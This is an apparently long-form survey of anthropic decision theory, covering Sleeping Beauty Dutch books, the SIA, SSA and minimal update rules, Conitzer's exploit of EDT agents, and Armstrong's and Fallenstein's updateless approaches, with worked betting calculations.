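On Sunday her credence in heads is 1/2 under any update rule, so the first bet is worth 3ε/2 to her and she takes it. Suppose she follows EDT and updates by SIA. On waking, she gives tails a probability of 2/3, and she knows that if the coin landed tails she will accept at both wakings or neither. Accepting is therefore worth

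1/3 × (−$20 + ε) + 2/3 × 2 × ($5 + ε) = 5ε/3.

This is slightly more than nothing, so she accepts and loses almost $5. A follower of FDT who updates by SIA before setting FDT(awake) does the same calculation and loses the same amount.

A follower of CDT who updates by SIA counts only the current bet. She values it at about 1/3 × −$20 + 2/3 × $5 = −$3.33, so she refuses. A follower of EDT who uses the minimal rule counts both bets if the coin lands tails but keeps her credence at 1/2. She values accepting at about 1/2 × −$20 + 1/2 × $10 = −$5 and also refuses. Halfers who follow CDT refuse too, but they are vulnerable to an earlier Dutch book by Christopher Hitchcock. His Sunday bet loses about $15 on heads and wins about $15 on tails, and his waking bet wins about $10 on heads and loses about $10 on tails. The table shows what each agent thinks the two waking bets are worth, ignoring ε except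 where it determines the choice.

| Beauty's theory and update rule | Briggs's waking bet | Hitchcock's waking bet |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with SIA | −$3.33 | −$3.33 |
| EDT with SIA | Just above 0, accepts | −$10 |
| CDT with the minimal rule | −$7.50 | Just above 0, accepts |
| EDT with the minimal rule | −$5 | −$5 |

Briggs counts bets as a Dutch book only if the agent would accept them while knowing how the bookmaker will offer them. An attempt by Joseph Halpern to exploit thirders fails this test. His bookmaker offers Beauty one follow-up bet, on Monday, in which she loses $20 on heads and wins $10 on tails. If she knows that he comes only on Mondays, she can infer from his arrival that it is Monday, so her credence in heads returns to 1/2 and she refuses the bet. If he comes at every waking, she finishes about $5 ahead on tails. Briggs's bookmaker comes at every waking and can sleep and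 forget alongside Beauty, so he needs no information that she lacks.

### Betting as if heads had probability 1/5

Briggs's waking bet risks $20 on heads to win $5 on tails. At these 4 to 1 odds, a follower of EDT who updates by SIA is indifferent. Carlsmith makes the same point with a bet that loses $10 on tails. A thirder who counts both tails wakings and cares about them equally will demand a $40 prize on heads, because 1/3 × $40 = 2/3 × $20. She assigns heads probability 1/3 but bets as if it had probability 1/5. With N wakings on tails instead of two, she would bet as if heads had probability 1/(N² + 1), which is the squared weighting from the calculator bet.

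SSA can lead to the same odds. Suppose the researchers wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands, but ring a bell if it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads. She wakes and hears no bell. If all her wakings are in the reference class, hearing no bell has probability 1/2 given heads and 1 given tails, so her credence in heads is 1/3. Briggs's bets, unchanged, then lead her to a predictable loss if she follows EDT. A commenter on Christiano's post *EDT with updating double counts* thinks that a related copying case counts against combining EDT with either SIA or SSA.

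The certainty of the loss matters less than it seems to. If Beauty skips the Sunday bet but accepts at every waking, she loses about $20 on heads and wins about $10 on tails, an average loss of $5. If she also takes the Sunday bet, she is certain to lose that amount. A defense of updating has to justify her willingness, once awake, to accept bets that she would have paid up to $5 on Sunday to avoid.

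### From bad bets to bad beliefs

Briggs concludes from Dutch books like these that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3 if she follows CDT and 1/2 if she follows EDT. Zhang uses the same connection between decision theory and credence to argue that EDT suits Sleeping Beauty better than CDT, and that 1/2 is therefore the correct credence.

Zhang's version of halfing gains little from this. Zhang accepts a credence of 2/3 in heads for a Beauty who learns that it is Monday, and Briggs reports a Dutch book by Kai Draper and Joel Pust against anyone who does. For example, on Sunday a bookmaker could sell Beauty a ticket for $0.49 that pays $1 on tails. On Monday he tells her the day and sells her a ticket for $0.60 that pays $1 on heads. She has spent $1.09 and will get back $1 however the coin lands. EDT doesn't prevent this loss, because she buys each ticket only once, but the minimal rule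 does, because it keeps her credence in heads at 1/2 on Monday.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* calls the assumption behind such arguments pragmatism about anthropics. A pragmatist endorses an update rule if and only if she uses the probabilities it gives her to choose her acts and those choices meet standards such as avoiding a Dutch book. She also thinks there is no independent reason to prefer one rule to another. DiGiovanni rejects both parts of this view and defends an agent who combines EDT with SIA, or with SSA and a wide reference class. Critics have challenged each of the four main premises of this defence.

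### A bad plan and a reasonable act

DiGiovanni's first premise is that a loss across a whole plan does not show that any later act in it was wrong. If Beauty could choose among combinations of bets on Sunday, she would have nothing to update on. She would take only the Sunday bet, because she would see that taking them all guarantees a loss. But if she wakes without having made that choice, she can decide only whether to accept the bet now on offer. Given her beliefs, including those about what her choice determines, accepting has positive expected value. DiGiovanni compares this with counterfactual mugging, where an agent might commit before the toss to paying, but have no reason to pay if she first encounters the problem after the coin has landed heads.

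The comparison with counterfactual mugging is imperfect. In that case, the agent has seen heads and ruled out tails, so she can say she no longer cares about a world that doesn't exist. When Beauty wakes, she has ruled out neither result. She and her Sunday self consider the same two worlds but give them different weights, and she needs a reason for the change.

DiGiovanni also cites the philosopher Brian Hedden, who argues that rationality applies to a person at a time, not to a person's whole life. Several people can each act rationally and predictably end up worse off, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and Hedden sees no reason why this couldn't also happen to one person at several times. However, Conitzer (2015) notes in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* that the prisoners do badly because they want different things, whereas agents who share one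 account want the same thing.

People with a shared account can lose money without reasoning badly if their evidence differs. Suppose one partner has seen a forecast giving a 60% chance of rain, and the other has seen one giving 40%. A bookmaker sells the first a $1 ticket on rain for $0.55 and the second a $1 ticket on no rain for $0.55. Together they have paid $1.10 for tickets that will return $1 whatever the weather. By Hedden's comparison, Beauty's loss therefore doesn't show that she reasoned badly if waking gives her evidence that she lacked on Sunday. Thirders and halfers disagree about whether it does, so the Dutch book cannot settle their dispute.

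Philosophers already had reasons to be wary of diachronic Dutch books. One diachronic Dutch book argument supports the Reflection Principle, which says that a person's credence now should equal the credence she expects to have later. But someone who knows she will forget what she ate tonight should not become less sure of it now. In response, Briggs distinguishes Dutch books that reveal incoherence from those that reveal only self-doubt. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* objects that Briggs's test for this distinction sets too demanding a standard for coherence and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt.

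Beauty's memory loss might also excuse her. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, points out that if the coin lands tails she cannot keep any information she received on Monday, so she is bound to break the norms for an ideal reasoner. Norms that take her limits into account then apply instead. This may be the right way to think about Beauty, but it doesn't excuse the people with green marbles, who forget nothing and still accept a trade they had agreed to refuse.

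### Committing in advance

The second premise is that an updating agent can avoid a loss she foresees, because EDT itself tells her to commit on Sunday to refusing the waking bet. Critics ask in what sense she still endorses SIA if she arranges never to act on it. They also object that her conduct is inconsistent over time, since she would accept the bet if she had not had the chance to commit.

DiGiovanni replies that EDT ranks only available acts. An agent who has committed to refusing a bet can no longer accept it, so her refusal doesn't conflict with her beliefs. If she hasn't committed, she uses those beliefs to choose. This is consistent, but it leaves her dependent on having both the foresight and the means to commit. Beauty can foresee Briggs's bets because the bookmaker must tell her about them, but agents often can't foresee the offers they will face.

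Zhang suggests a related way out for the halfer who follows CDT and faces Hitchcock's bets. If she expects to accept at any other waking, then accepting and refusing both have negative expected value for her now, unless ε is large. She can therefore tell that she is in a bad position, and Zhang thinks that she should have refused to join the experiment or should ask the researchers to stop it. A follower of EDT with SIA who is offered Briggs's waking bet can't tell this from her options, because she values refusing at zero and accepting at slightly more than zero. She sees the problem only if she considers the bets from her point of view on Sunday.

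Wei Dai raised a broader worry in a comment on DiGiovanni's post. Agents often expect their later selves to act against their present preferences, because those later selves will update or come to care only about themselves. The agents may not yet know enough to commit to a particular policy, but if they can modify themselves, they should become updateless and give up values that favour one instance over another. Most agents at most times would then descend from agents who had made this change. Dai finds it strange that updating could be philosophically correct if almost nobody would do it.

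DiGiovanni agrees that such an agent should become updateless, but only with respect to the probabilities she has when she makes the change, which can already reflect everything she has learned by then. Agents whose predecessors bound them not to update have a reason to follow that policy, but an agent with no such predecessor does not. This answers the argument from numbers, because the number of agents who have bound themselves is evidence of how useful the commitment is, but not of what an unbound agent should do.

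Dai then asked why the date of the change should matter. Suppose someone resolves to become updateless later, using today's probabilities. When the day comes, he could reason that he would have made the same resolution at fifteen if he had known about the idea, and that he should therefore use the probabilities he had at fifteen. DiGiovanni sees no mistake to correct, because the fifteen-year-old's point of view is no longer his. Another commenter asked whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to be able to fix their choices for life. Dai's question is harder for those who think an agent should act as she would have committed to act, since they must say which earlier self would have made the commitment. An updating agent avoids the question by treating only actual commitments as binding.

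Some people hold that an agent ought to choose whatever is best according to an earlier prior, whether or not the agent made any commitment. DiGiovanni doesn't claim to refute them, but points out that they are assuming what the Dutch book was supposed to establish. An agent who doesn't already accept that standard has no reason to treat a predictable loss as proof of an error.

### Beliefs that depend on a decision theory

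DiGiovanni's third premise is that beliefs about the world should not depend on a person's decision theory or on how much she cares about others. A pragmatist Beauty who is unsure whether EDT or CDT is correct seems to have to adjust her credence in heads to reflect that uncertainty. Her credence also seems to depend on her values, since a Beauty who cares only about the winnings of her present waking has no reason to count both bets. Carlsmith is also surprised that people change their beliefs in order to bet a certain way, when they could just bet that way. In Transparent Newcomb, someone who wants to take one box can do so without persuading herself that the boxes are opaque.

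*How to not do decision theory backwards* (DiGiovanni, 2026) generalizes the point with a friend who plays a new dice game because it seems intuitively right. He can't work out the odds, so he assigns higher probabilities to the outcomes on which he wins, and then says that playing has positive expected value. DiGiovanni thinks that people who choose beliefs to fit the verdicts they want make the same mistake. He makes a similar complaint about FDT, whose supporters often identify the agent with an algorithm because this gives the answers they like. He acknowledges that rejecting this kind of reasoning would arguably undermine most Dutch book arguments. This is a problem for defenders of updating, because one of the standard arguments for conditionalization is David Lewis's diachronic Dutch book against people who violate it.

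A critic in the comments on DiGiovanni's 2024 post agrees that it is bizarre to fit beliefs to a decision theory, but draws the opposite conclusion. He compares SIA and EDT to two recipes for purple paint, one that adds red before blue and one that adds it after. Each works, but someone who follows both adds red twice and doesn't get purple. Similarly, he argues, Beauty can allow for the second waking on tails by changing her probabilities or by changing what she stands to gain, but not both. DiGiovanni replies that SIA and EDT do different jobs, since SIA is a rule for belief and EDT is a rule for choice, and that matching the best advance plan was never the goal.

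The comparison with paint applies better to Beauty's bets than to her beliefs. It shows that she should not use both adjustments if she wants to bet as she would have planned on Sunday. But she could keep a credence of 1/3 and choose by Sunday's probabilities, as someone using the FDT equation with a prior does. Her bets would then match that plan, and nobody could tell from them what she believed about the coin.

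The pragmatist's best support may come from accuracy rather than bets. Suppose Beauty gives heads a credence of x at each waking, and a researcher scores her error as the squared distance between her credence and the truth. If he adds the errors at all wakings, her expected score is 1/2 × (1 − x)² + 1/2 × 2x², which is lowest at x = 1/3. If he averages them within each experiment, the second term becomes 1/2 × x², and the score is lowest at x = 1/2. Briggs argues that followers of CDT and EDT should measure expected inaccuracy differently, and that thirding is more accurate by the CDT measure and halfing by the EDT measure. Schwarz also suggests, for a variant of the problem, that the credence Beauty should plan to have may depend on whether she evaluates the plan by EDT or CDT. If Briggs and Schwarz are right, someone who cares only about accuracy still has to decide how to treat her other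 instances.

### Whether waking is evidence

The fourth premise is that SIA and SSA have independent support. DiGiovanni relies on the derivation that assumes I might have been any of the observers in a world, and adds that beliefs are basic to an agent and do not exist merely to set betting odds. Someone who made only one decision in her life would face no long run of bets and no Dutch book, but she would still need reasonable beliefs before choosing.

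Christiano disagrees. He thinks updating only describes part of an expected utility calculation. He allows principles such as simplicity to constrain an agent's prior, but holds that no further principle requires her to revise it. DiGiovanni sees no good reason to use such principles to choose between priors but not between update rules. An agent can also wonder whether the universe contains many copies of her even when nothing she might do depends on the answer, and Christiano's account leaves that question unanswered. Carlsmith writes that his questions about anthropics don't feel centrally about betting, and that sometimes he is simply curious about the truth.

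Other critics say that the anthropic updates are bad probability theory, so the bets are irrelevant. One objects that DiGiovanni admits some merit in the view that I could only have been the person I am, then adopts the alternative without arguing for it. This critic holds that nobody should update on waking in Sleeping Beauty, whatever their decision theory. The objection is a fair criticism of the derivation, which DiGiovanni presents as plausible rather than compulsory. But it does not establish the minimal rule, because that rule also needs an assumption about who I might have been.

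Zhang gives a more detailed case of this kind. Suppose a game pays $1 on heads and $2 on tails. Over many rounds, a third of the winnings come from heads, but nobody would conclude that heads has probability 1/3. Zhang thinks thirders make this mistake when they count wakings instead of experiments. Zhang also relies on David Lewis's point that Beauty was sure to wake either way. Thirders can reply that "I am awake now" is different evidence from "Beauty wakes at some point", and only the second was certain.

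Michael Titelbaum's variant, Technicolor Beauty, is a further challenge to halfers. A friend rolls a die on Sunday. If the result is odd, he shows Beauty a red paper on Monday and, if she wakes, a blue one on Tuesday. If it is even, he reverses the colours. If Beauty sees a red paper, she can rule out only the combination of heads and an even roll. Three equally likely combinations remain, one with heads, so her credence in heads should be 1/3. The same reasoning applies if she sees blue. Titelbaum concludes that her credence should already have been 1/3 when she woke, before she saw the paper.

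Zhang correctly objects that "Beauty sees red" and "Beauty sees blue" are not exclusive, because she sees both on tails. Each has probability 3/4, so she can't average over them to show that her credence in heads was 1/3 before she looked. But Zhang accepts that it is 1/3 once she has seen either colour. A halfer who uses the minimal rule therefore becomes a thirder after seeing any random detail that differs between wakings, such as the position of a fly. Briggs counts this instability against halfing. The change to 1/3 also removes the protection that the minimal rule gave a follower of EDT. If Beauty thinks that she would bet the same way whatever the colour, she counts both bets on tails and, with her new credence, accepts the bets in Briggs's original Dutch book.

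### An exploit that works under every update rule

A halfer could respond that under SSA, with only Beauty's wakings in the reference class, her credence in heads stays at 1/2 in Technicolor Beauty. Conitzer therefore devised a case where the choice of rule makes no difference. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday and forgets Monday's waking. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's.

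| Coins | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| White, grey | White | Grey |
| White, opposite | White | Black |
| Black, opposite | Black | White |
| Black, grey | Black | Grey |

The four rows are equally likely. If Beauty wakes in a white room, she can rule out only the last row. Each of the other three has two wakings, exactly one in a white room. SIA, SSA with all her wakings in the reference class, and the minimal rule therefore all give each of these rows a probability of 1/3, and the probability that the second coin landed "opposite" is 2/3.

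Before the experiment, a bookmaker sells Beauty a ticket for $20 that pays $42 if the second coin lands grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he sells her a ticket for $24 that pays $33 if the coin landed "opposite". If she buys every ticket and the coin lands grey, she gains $22 and loses $24. If it lands "opposite", she loses $20 and gains $9 twice. Either way, she is $2 worse off.

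Everyone buys the first ticket, since it is worth $1 on average. In a white room, a follower of CDT values the second ticket at 2/3 × $9 − 1/3 × $24 = −$2 and refuses. A follower of EDT reasons that the colour of the room doesn't matter to her decision, so if she buys in a white room, she also buys in a black one. She therefore values buying at 2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = $4 and accepts. Before the experiment, buying at every offer had an expected value of 1/2 × $18 − 1/2 × $24 = −$3.

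Her calculation goes wrong because she counts the black-room purchases that win and none of those that lose. Buying in a black room loses money only when the coins land black and grey, and seeing a white room has ruled that out. Even an imperfect connection between her choices can lead her to buy. If buying in a white room raises the probability that she buys in a black one by c, the ticket is worth $6c − $2 to her, so she buys it whenever c is above 1/3.

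Beauty could avoid the loss by treating her choice in one room as no evidence about her choice in the other. Conitzer finds this unreasonable, because if we see someone treat a person on her left kindly, we expect her to treat people on her right kindly too, unless we know of some relevant difference. Beauty might even have learned from a brain scan that the colour of a room has no influence on her decisions. Conitzer also describes a version without memory loss, in which two psychologically identical Beauties share an account. One wakes when the room would have been white, and the other when it would have been black. The same calculation still leads both to buy.

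Conitzer calls the result a serious blow to EDT. DiGiovanni concludes instead that if avoiding exploitation is the test for an update rule, EDT with the minimal rule fails it too. A commenter objected that a second flawed theory is no excuse for the first. That objection is sound if DiGiovanni's point is used to defend the agent's bets. But the case is a strong reply to anyone who uses Dutch books to choose between update rules, because here the agent loses the same amount under all of them. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer, 2015), a companion paper on self-locating beliefs, Conitzer likewise warns that an agent may act strangely for reasons unrelated to her beliefs. The paper does prove one result in favour of thirding. In games where the payoffs from separate decisions add up, a thirder who follows CDT always maximizes her expected payoff as judged in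 advance, while a halfer who follows CDT sometimes does not. Conitzer doesn't think this necessarily settles what Beauty should believe.

An agent who compares whole policies using prior probabilities avoids Conitzer's trap. She values buying in both rooms at −$3 and buying in only one at −$1.50, so she never buys. A follower of FDT who updates first avoids it only if she treats FDT(white) and FDT(black) as independent, the same assumption that led the guard and the inmate to defect against each other. If she links the two outputs so that she can cooperate with her twin, but still updates before choosing, she values the ticket at $4 and buys it.

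## Choosing without a probability of being anyone in particular

An agent who uses her prior to compare policies escapes Conitzer's trap without asking which day it is. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) extends this approach to anthropic problems in general. An agent who follows anthropic decision theory (ADT) does not assign a probability to being any particular observer. She uses only what thirders and halfers agree on: the probability an outsider would give each possible world, her own values, and the fact that her copies will decide as she does.

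Armstrong leaves out self-locating credences because behaviour doesn't reveal them. An agent who follows EDT and uses SSA generally acts like one who follows CDT and uses SIA, so nobody can work out an agent's update rule from her choices alone. Armstrong also thinks that if we can't use Dutch books to choose between SIA and SSA, probability is likely the wrong tool for these problems.

### The price of a coupon

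Suppose that at every waking someone offers Beauty a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. On Sunday she works out the highest price x that she wants her later selves to pay. If she cares about the total, perhaps because all the money goes to one cause, she counts both purchases on tails. Buying is then worth

1/2 × 2(1 − x) + 1/2 × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2,

so she wants them to buy when x is below 2/3. Suppose instead that she cares about the average winnings of the Beauties who wake, and treats Monday's and Tuesday's as two people. Buying is then worth

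1/2 × (1 − x) + 1/2 × (−x) = 1/2 − x,

and she wants them to buy only when x is below 1/2.

A thirder and a halfer who each counted only the coupon in front of them would stop buying at the same two prices as these two Beauties, but both Beauties give heads a probability of 1/2 throughout. They disagree about whether a gain to two people is better than the same gain to one, as total and average utilitarians do.

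Averaging brings back the reference class problem in a new form. If Beauty's average also includes k other people, whom the bet does not affect, the most she will pay for the bet is (2k + 2)/(3k + 4), which rises from 1/2 towards 2/3 as k grows. This equals the probability that SSA assigns to tails when the reference class contains k other observer-moments. Under ADT, choosing a reference class becomes choosing whose welfare to average, which average utilitarians have to do anyway.

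### Three principles

The choice Beauty calculates on Sunday determines what she does on waking only if she keeps to it. Armstrong therefore assumes *anthropic diachronic consistency*, the principle that an agent can commit herself to a future decision unless her later self forgets the commitment or has different preferences. Beauty can commit all her later selves on Sunday because she remembers Sunday at every waking, but she could not commit her Tuesday self on Monday because she would forget the commitment.

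Some versions of the problem have no Sunday on which Beauty could make a plan. In the *incubator* case, a machine creates one person if a coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, and nobody exists beforehand. Under Armstrong's principle of *irrelevant outside details*, agents who face the same choices, with the same consequences and probabilities, should decide alike however their situation came about. People from the incubator should therefore choose as if an earlier Beauty had planned for them.

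To support this principle, Armstrong imagines that a second drug makes Beauty forget everything before Monday, and someone offers to sell her those memories back while she decides about the coupon. It seems she should pay nothing for them, since they contain no information about the coin. This won't persuade someone who, like DiGiovanni, thinks that only actual commitments bind an agent, because such a person would want the memories to find out whether she had made one.

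Selfish agents need a further principle, *irrelevant inside details*. Under this principle, if two situations have the same possible outcomes, with the same utilities for each agent, the agents should choose the same way in both. Beauties who reason identically cannot give different answers, so the only possible outcomes are those in which they all buy or all refuse. A follower of CDT can object that this assumes EDT's treatment of copies. Armstrong suggests treating the principle as a deal that all selfish agents would want everyone to keep. That explains why they would want others to follow it, but gives a follower of CDT no reason to follow it herself.

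### What selfishness means among copies

Two selfish copies have the same thoughts but want different things, because each wants the money for herself. To tell them apart, Armstrong calls one Sleeping Beauty and the other Snow White. Both exist if the coin lands tails, but only one exists if it lands heads, and it is equally likely to be either. The table shows how Beauty values a world in which everyone who exists buys the coupon.

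| World | Probability | Physically selfish Beauty | Psychologically selfish Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |

A physically selfish Beauty cares about only one body, so she is indifferent to what happens if only Snow White exists. Buying is worth 1/2 − 3x/4 to her, so she pays up to 2/3. A psychologically selfish Beauty cares about whoever has her mind, so on heads she cares about whichever copy exists. On tails she still ignores the other copy. Buying is worth 1/2 − x to her, so she pays up to 1/2.

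The calculation for physical selfishness is odd because someone who plainly exists has to take account of a world in which she doesn't. Armstrong is unsure whether a person can reason from behind a veil of ignorance about her own existence. He concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept, and that agents who could redefine it for themselves would have a motive to do so.

Wei Dai found a related difficulty for UDT. Two copies of an updateless agent rank whole worlds the same way, so they agree about how much the first copy matters compared with the second, whereas each copy of an ordinary selfish human would favour itself. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai considers whether we should freeze our selfish values, rewind them to an earlier state or keep a decision theory that leaves room for them, and reaches no conclusion.

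### Values in place of update rules

Armstrong compares ADT with the older theories by asking how much an agent thinks her choice affects. With *individual impact*, she believes that her decision has no correlation with those of her copies. With *total impact*, she believes that it controls them all. In the coupon case the correspondences are:

| Values of the ADT agent | Same choices as | Pays up to |
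|---|---|---|
| Total welfare, or a single cause | SIA with individual impact, or SSA with total impact | 2/3 |
| Average welfare of the copies | SSA with individual impact | 1/2 |
| Psychologically selfish | SSA with individual impact | 1/2 |
| Physically selfish | SIA with individual impact | 2/3 |

The table leaves out SIA with total impact. Someone who combined them would double count and pay up to 4/5 for a coupon. An ADT agent would pay that much only if she cared twice as much about each coupon bought on tails as about one bought on heads. None of Armstrong's types of agent has such values, so ADT rules out double counting in this case, but it doesn't show whether SIA or total impact is wrong.

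The correspondences hold only when everyone whose decisions match also has the same evidence. In the charity game with one or nine deciders, a decider who uses SSA with all ten people in the reference class and assumes total impact says "yea", but a follower of ADT who wants to help the charity keeps to the better plan and says "nay".

### Agents who are not identical

The principles above assume that the agents are exact copies and know it. To extend them, Armstrong defines a *linking* as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is *self-confirming* if agents who both believe it reach decisions that make it true. For example, identical twins who believe that they will decide alike do so, which makes that linking self-confirming. The linking that they will decide differently is not self-confirming, because twins who both believe it reason from it in the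 same way and still decide alike.

An ADT agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same. She then maximizes expected utility given that linking, using the outsider's probabilities. For example, suppose the guard and the inmate both believe they will make the same choice. The guard then compares mutual cooperation, worth 4 to her, with mutual defection, worth 0. For the inmate, the same outcomes are worth 3 and −1. Both therefore cooperate, which makes their belief true.

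The belief that they will decide independently is self-confirming too, and it leads both to defect. Here the cooperative linking is better for both agents, but in other cases different linkings favour different agents, who would then have to negotiate over the gains. Armstrong assumes an agreed method for dividing the gains but doesn't supply one, so he recommends ADT as a useful practice rather than as the ideal decision theory.

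Small differences can also break a linking. Suppose each Beauty has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at 5p more than its face value. The belief that both will decide alike is self-confirming when the price is below 2/3 of a pound, or more than 5p above that. Between those prices, a Beauty who likes the colour might buy while one who doesn't refuses, so the belief is no longer self-confirming. Without the linking, each counts only her own coupon, which is worth about 50p or 55p by the prior, so neither buys.

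Armstrong describes ADT as the anthropic version of UDT and FDT, which are far more general. When the Beauties are identical, the FDT equation gives the same result as ADT if P is a prior, because setting FDT(awake) to "buy" buys one coupon on heads and two on tails. When the agents differ, a follower of FDT relies on her model of which outputs depend on one another, whereas a follower of ADT asks whether believing in a connection would make it real.

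In the comments on *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory*, Armstrong agreed that ADT is only a fragment of UDT. He had hoped ADT would introduce UDT to philosophers through assumptions they already found natural. Seven philosophy journals rejected the paper, some because their reviewers were committed to treating anthropics as a matter of probability.

### Bets on a larger universe

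In ADT, the Presumptuous Philosopher's confidence in the larger universe becomes a willingness to bet on it. Suppose the two theories are equally likely, and that one such philosopher lives in the smaller universe and N in the larger (a trillion trillion in Armstrong's version). If he is a total utilitarian, he will risk up to £N to win £1 on the larger universe, because N philosophers win £1 each if it is real and only one loses his stake if it isn't. If there were just one such philosopher in each universe, he would bet at even odds.

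Armstrong says that a selfish philosopher also bets at even odds, since he gains nothing from the other philosophers' winnings. This is true of a psychologically selfish philosopher, but a physically selfish one has only a 1 in N chance of existing in the smaller universe. By Armstrong's own method, he therefore discounts his losses there and will risk up to £N as well.

Armstrong is right that the total utilitarian's bet is no stranger than maximizing expected utility when the probabilities are tiny and the utilities huge, but many people find such bets very strange. The philosopher would also be slow to respond to evidence. If an experiment that errs once in a million times favoured the smaller universe, he would still risk a million trillion pounds to win £1 on the larger one.

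Dai had considered the philosopher's original advice to cancel the experiment. Suppose that running it costs $1, and that skipping it and assuming the larger universe is real leads to one death if the smaller one is real instead. With a trillion times as many instances in the larger universe, an updateless agent compares a trillion dollars saved with one life lost. She may well cancel the experiment, though she still considers the two theories equally likely. Dai concluded that UDT turns problems about anthropic reasoning into problems about ethics. Someone could revise her values to fit her intuitions about what to believe, or her beliefs to fit her moral intuitions, depending on which intuitions are firmer. Dai has wavered between these responses.

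### A preference that looks like a fear of doom

The Doomsday Argument also has a counterpart in ADT. Suppose, as before, that there is a 10% chance that humanity ends after 200 billion people have lived and a 90% chance that it ends after 200 trillion. An average utilitarian divides every gain by the number of people who ever live. To her, a coupon that pays £1 if humanity lasts until 200 trillion people have lived is worth 0.9/(200 trillion). A guaranteed £1 is worth 0.1/(200 billion) + 0.9/(200 trillion), about 112 times as much, so she would swap the coupon for a penny.

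Someone who mistook an average utilitarian for a total utilitarian would infer from her bets that she thought early extinction 99% likely, the figure that SSA gives. She still thinks it 10% likely. Her apparent pessimism affects only bets tied to human survival. *Doomsday argument for anthropic decision theory* attributes such effects to the preferences of average utilitarians, not to any increase in the risk.

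The average utilitarian still acts as if she expects humanity to end soon. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a disaster in ten years ends humanity at the lower population total, and she can consume an amount X now or a larger amount Y in twenty years. Someone who cared only about the expected amount would wait if Y were more than 2X, but the average utilitarian waits only if Y is more than 1,001X. Armstrong attributes this to the peculiarity of average utilitarianism. On that account, her behavior is no reason to believe that doom is near, though it would still be a concern if average utilitarians were responsible for preventing it.

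Total utilitarians have a similar problem. SIA favours hypotheses on which many civilizations reach our stage. If many do, most must die out later, since none has visibly spread across the galaxy. In Armstrong's version, the main obstacle to civilizations is equally likely to come before or after our stage. If it comes after, many more civilizations reach our stage, and each has a 99% chance of extinction before the later date. A total utilitarian who assumes that all of them choose as she does gives most weight to this case, because it contains more civilizations. If there are enough of them, she waits only if Y is more than about 100X.

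### A minimal formal version

Benja Fallenstein's Simple Updateless Decision Theory (SUDT) reduces this way of choosing to a single formula. A problem consists of a set of possible worlds with prior probabilities P(w), a set of situations in which someone may have to decide, and the acts available in each. A policy π assigns an act to every situation. An outcome function o(w, π) gives the result of following π in world w, and u gives its utility. SUDT recommends the policy with the highest value of

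Σ P(w) × u(o(w, π)),

where the sum runs over all the worlds.

Fallenstein applies this to a case with a million people and a coin that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. On heads, Omega asks all of them to choose "H" or "T". On tails, it asks one of them at random. The world survives if everyone chooses "H" on heads, or if the person asked chooses "T" on tails. If everyone's policy is "H", the world survives with probability 1/1,000. If k people have the policy "T", it survives with probability 999/1,000 × k/1,000,000, which is highest when all million people do. SUDT therefore recommends "T" to everyone. But a person who updates on being asked finds heads about 1,000 times as likely as tails. If she also assumes that everyone will answer as she does, she chooses "H".

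The formula doesn't represent which situations anyone actually experiences, so it has no place for a self-locating credence. This makes SUDT easy to apply, but it also makes it harder to see why anyone would disagree. Fallenstein doesn't offer SUDT as a replacement for UDT. For example, when several policies are equally good, SUDT doesn't determine which one people who cannot communicate should follow.

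A commenter objected that Fallenstein's SUDT agent pays in counterfactual mugging only because her values are unselfish, and that someone who cared only about the world she was in would refuse. Fallenstein replied that values are part of the problem and that a decision theory shouldn't constrain them, but accepted that the objection has a stronger form. If an agent gives the same utility to every outcome in which nobody experiences the situation she is deciding in, she will choose in counterfactual mugging exactly as if she had updated. So the translation between beliefs and values works in both directions, and a defender of updating can use it too. Fallenstein answered that the equivalence fails when a decision determines whether the agent is a conscious observer at all.

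### What an agent without such credences can still believe

*Papers framing anthropic questions as decision problems* contains the objection that a follower of ADT counts utilities instead of using probabilities, and so violates the axioms for maximizing expected utility. This objection is hard to defend in the coupon case, because Beauty has an ordinary probability for the coin on Sunday. She uses it to choose the plan that maximizes her expected utility, and then carries out that plan.

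ADT doesn't prevent her from using everyday evidence either. Suppose the researchers ask for her decision after she has been awake for four hours if the coin landed tails, or three and a half if it landed heads. Her sense of time is right 75% of the time, and it feels like four hours. ADT excludes only probabilities that depend on the choice between SIA and SSA, and the reliability of her sense of time doesn't depend on that choice. If she cares about the total, she compares 2 × 0.75 × (1 − x) with 0.25 × x and pays up to 6/7. If she cares about the average, she pays up to 3/4. In each case, the evidence triples the odds at which she bets on tails.

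The source of the outsider's probabilities is less clear. A commenter on *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory* pointed out that Beauty's coin has an obvious probability of 1/2, but a universe full of brains produced by random fluctuations does not have an obvious probability. Imagining an outside observer doesn't help, because one has to decide which universe the observer is looking at. Armstrong answered that people can use whatever prior they like, and that SIA and SSA need one too. This is a fair reply to supporters of those rules, but an ADT agent depends more heavily on her prior, because she keeps using it to make choices no matter what she observes. Finnveden's doubt that people have a complete prior also applies to her.

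Armstrong also explained how such an agent should think about a random brain with her exact experiences. The agent is both herself and the brain, and controls what both do, so she shouldn't ask which one she is. When asked about the probability of being one or the other, Armstrong replied, "what do you need to know this for?" An unselfish agent can usually ignore the brain, since nothing it does has consequences.

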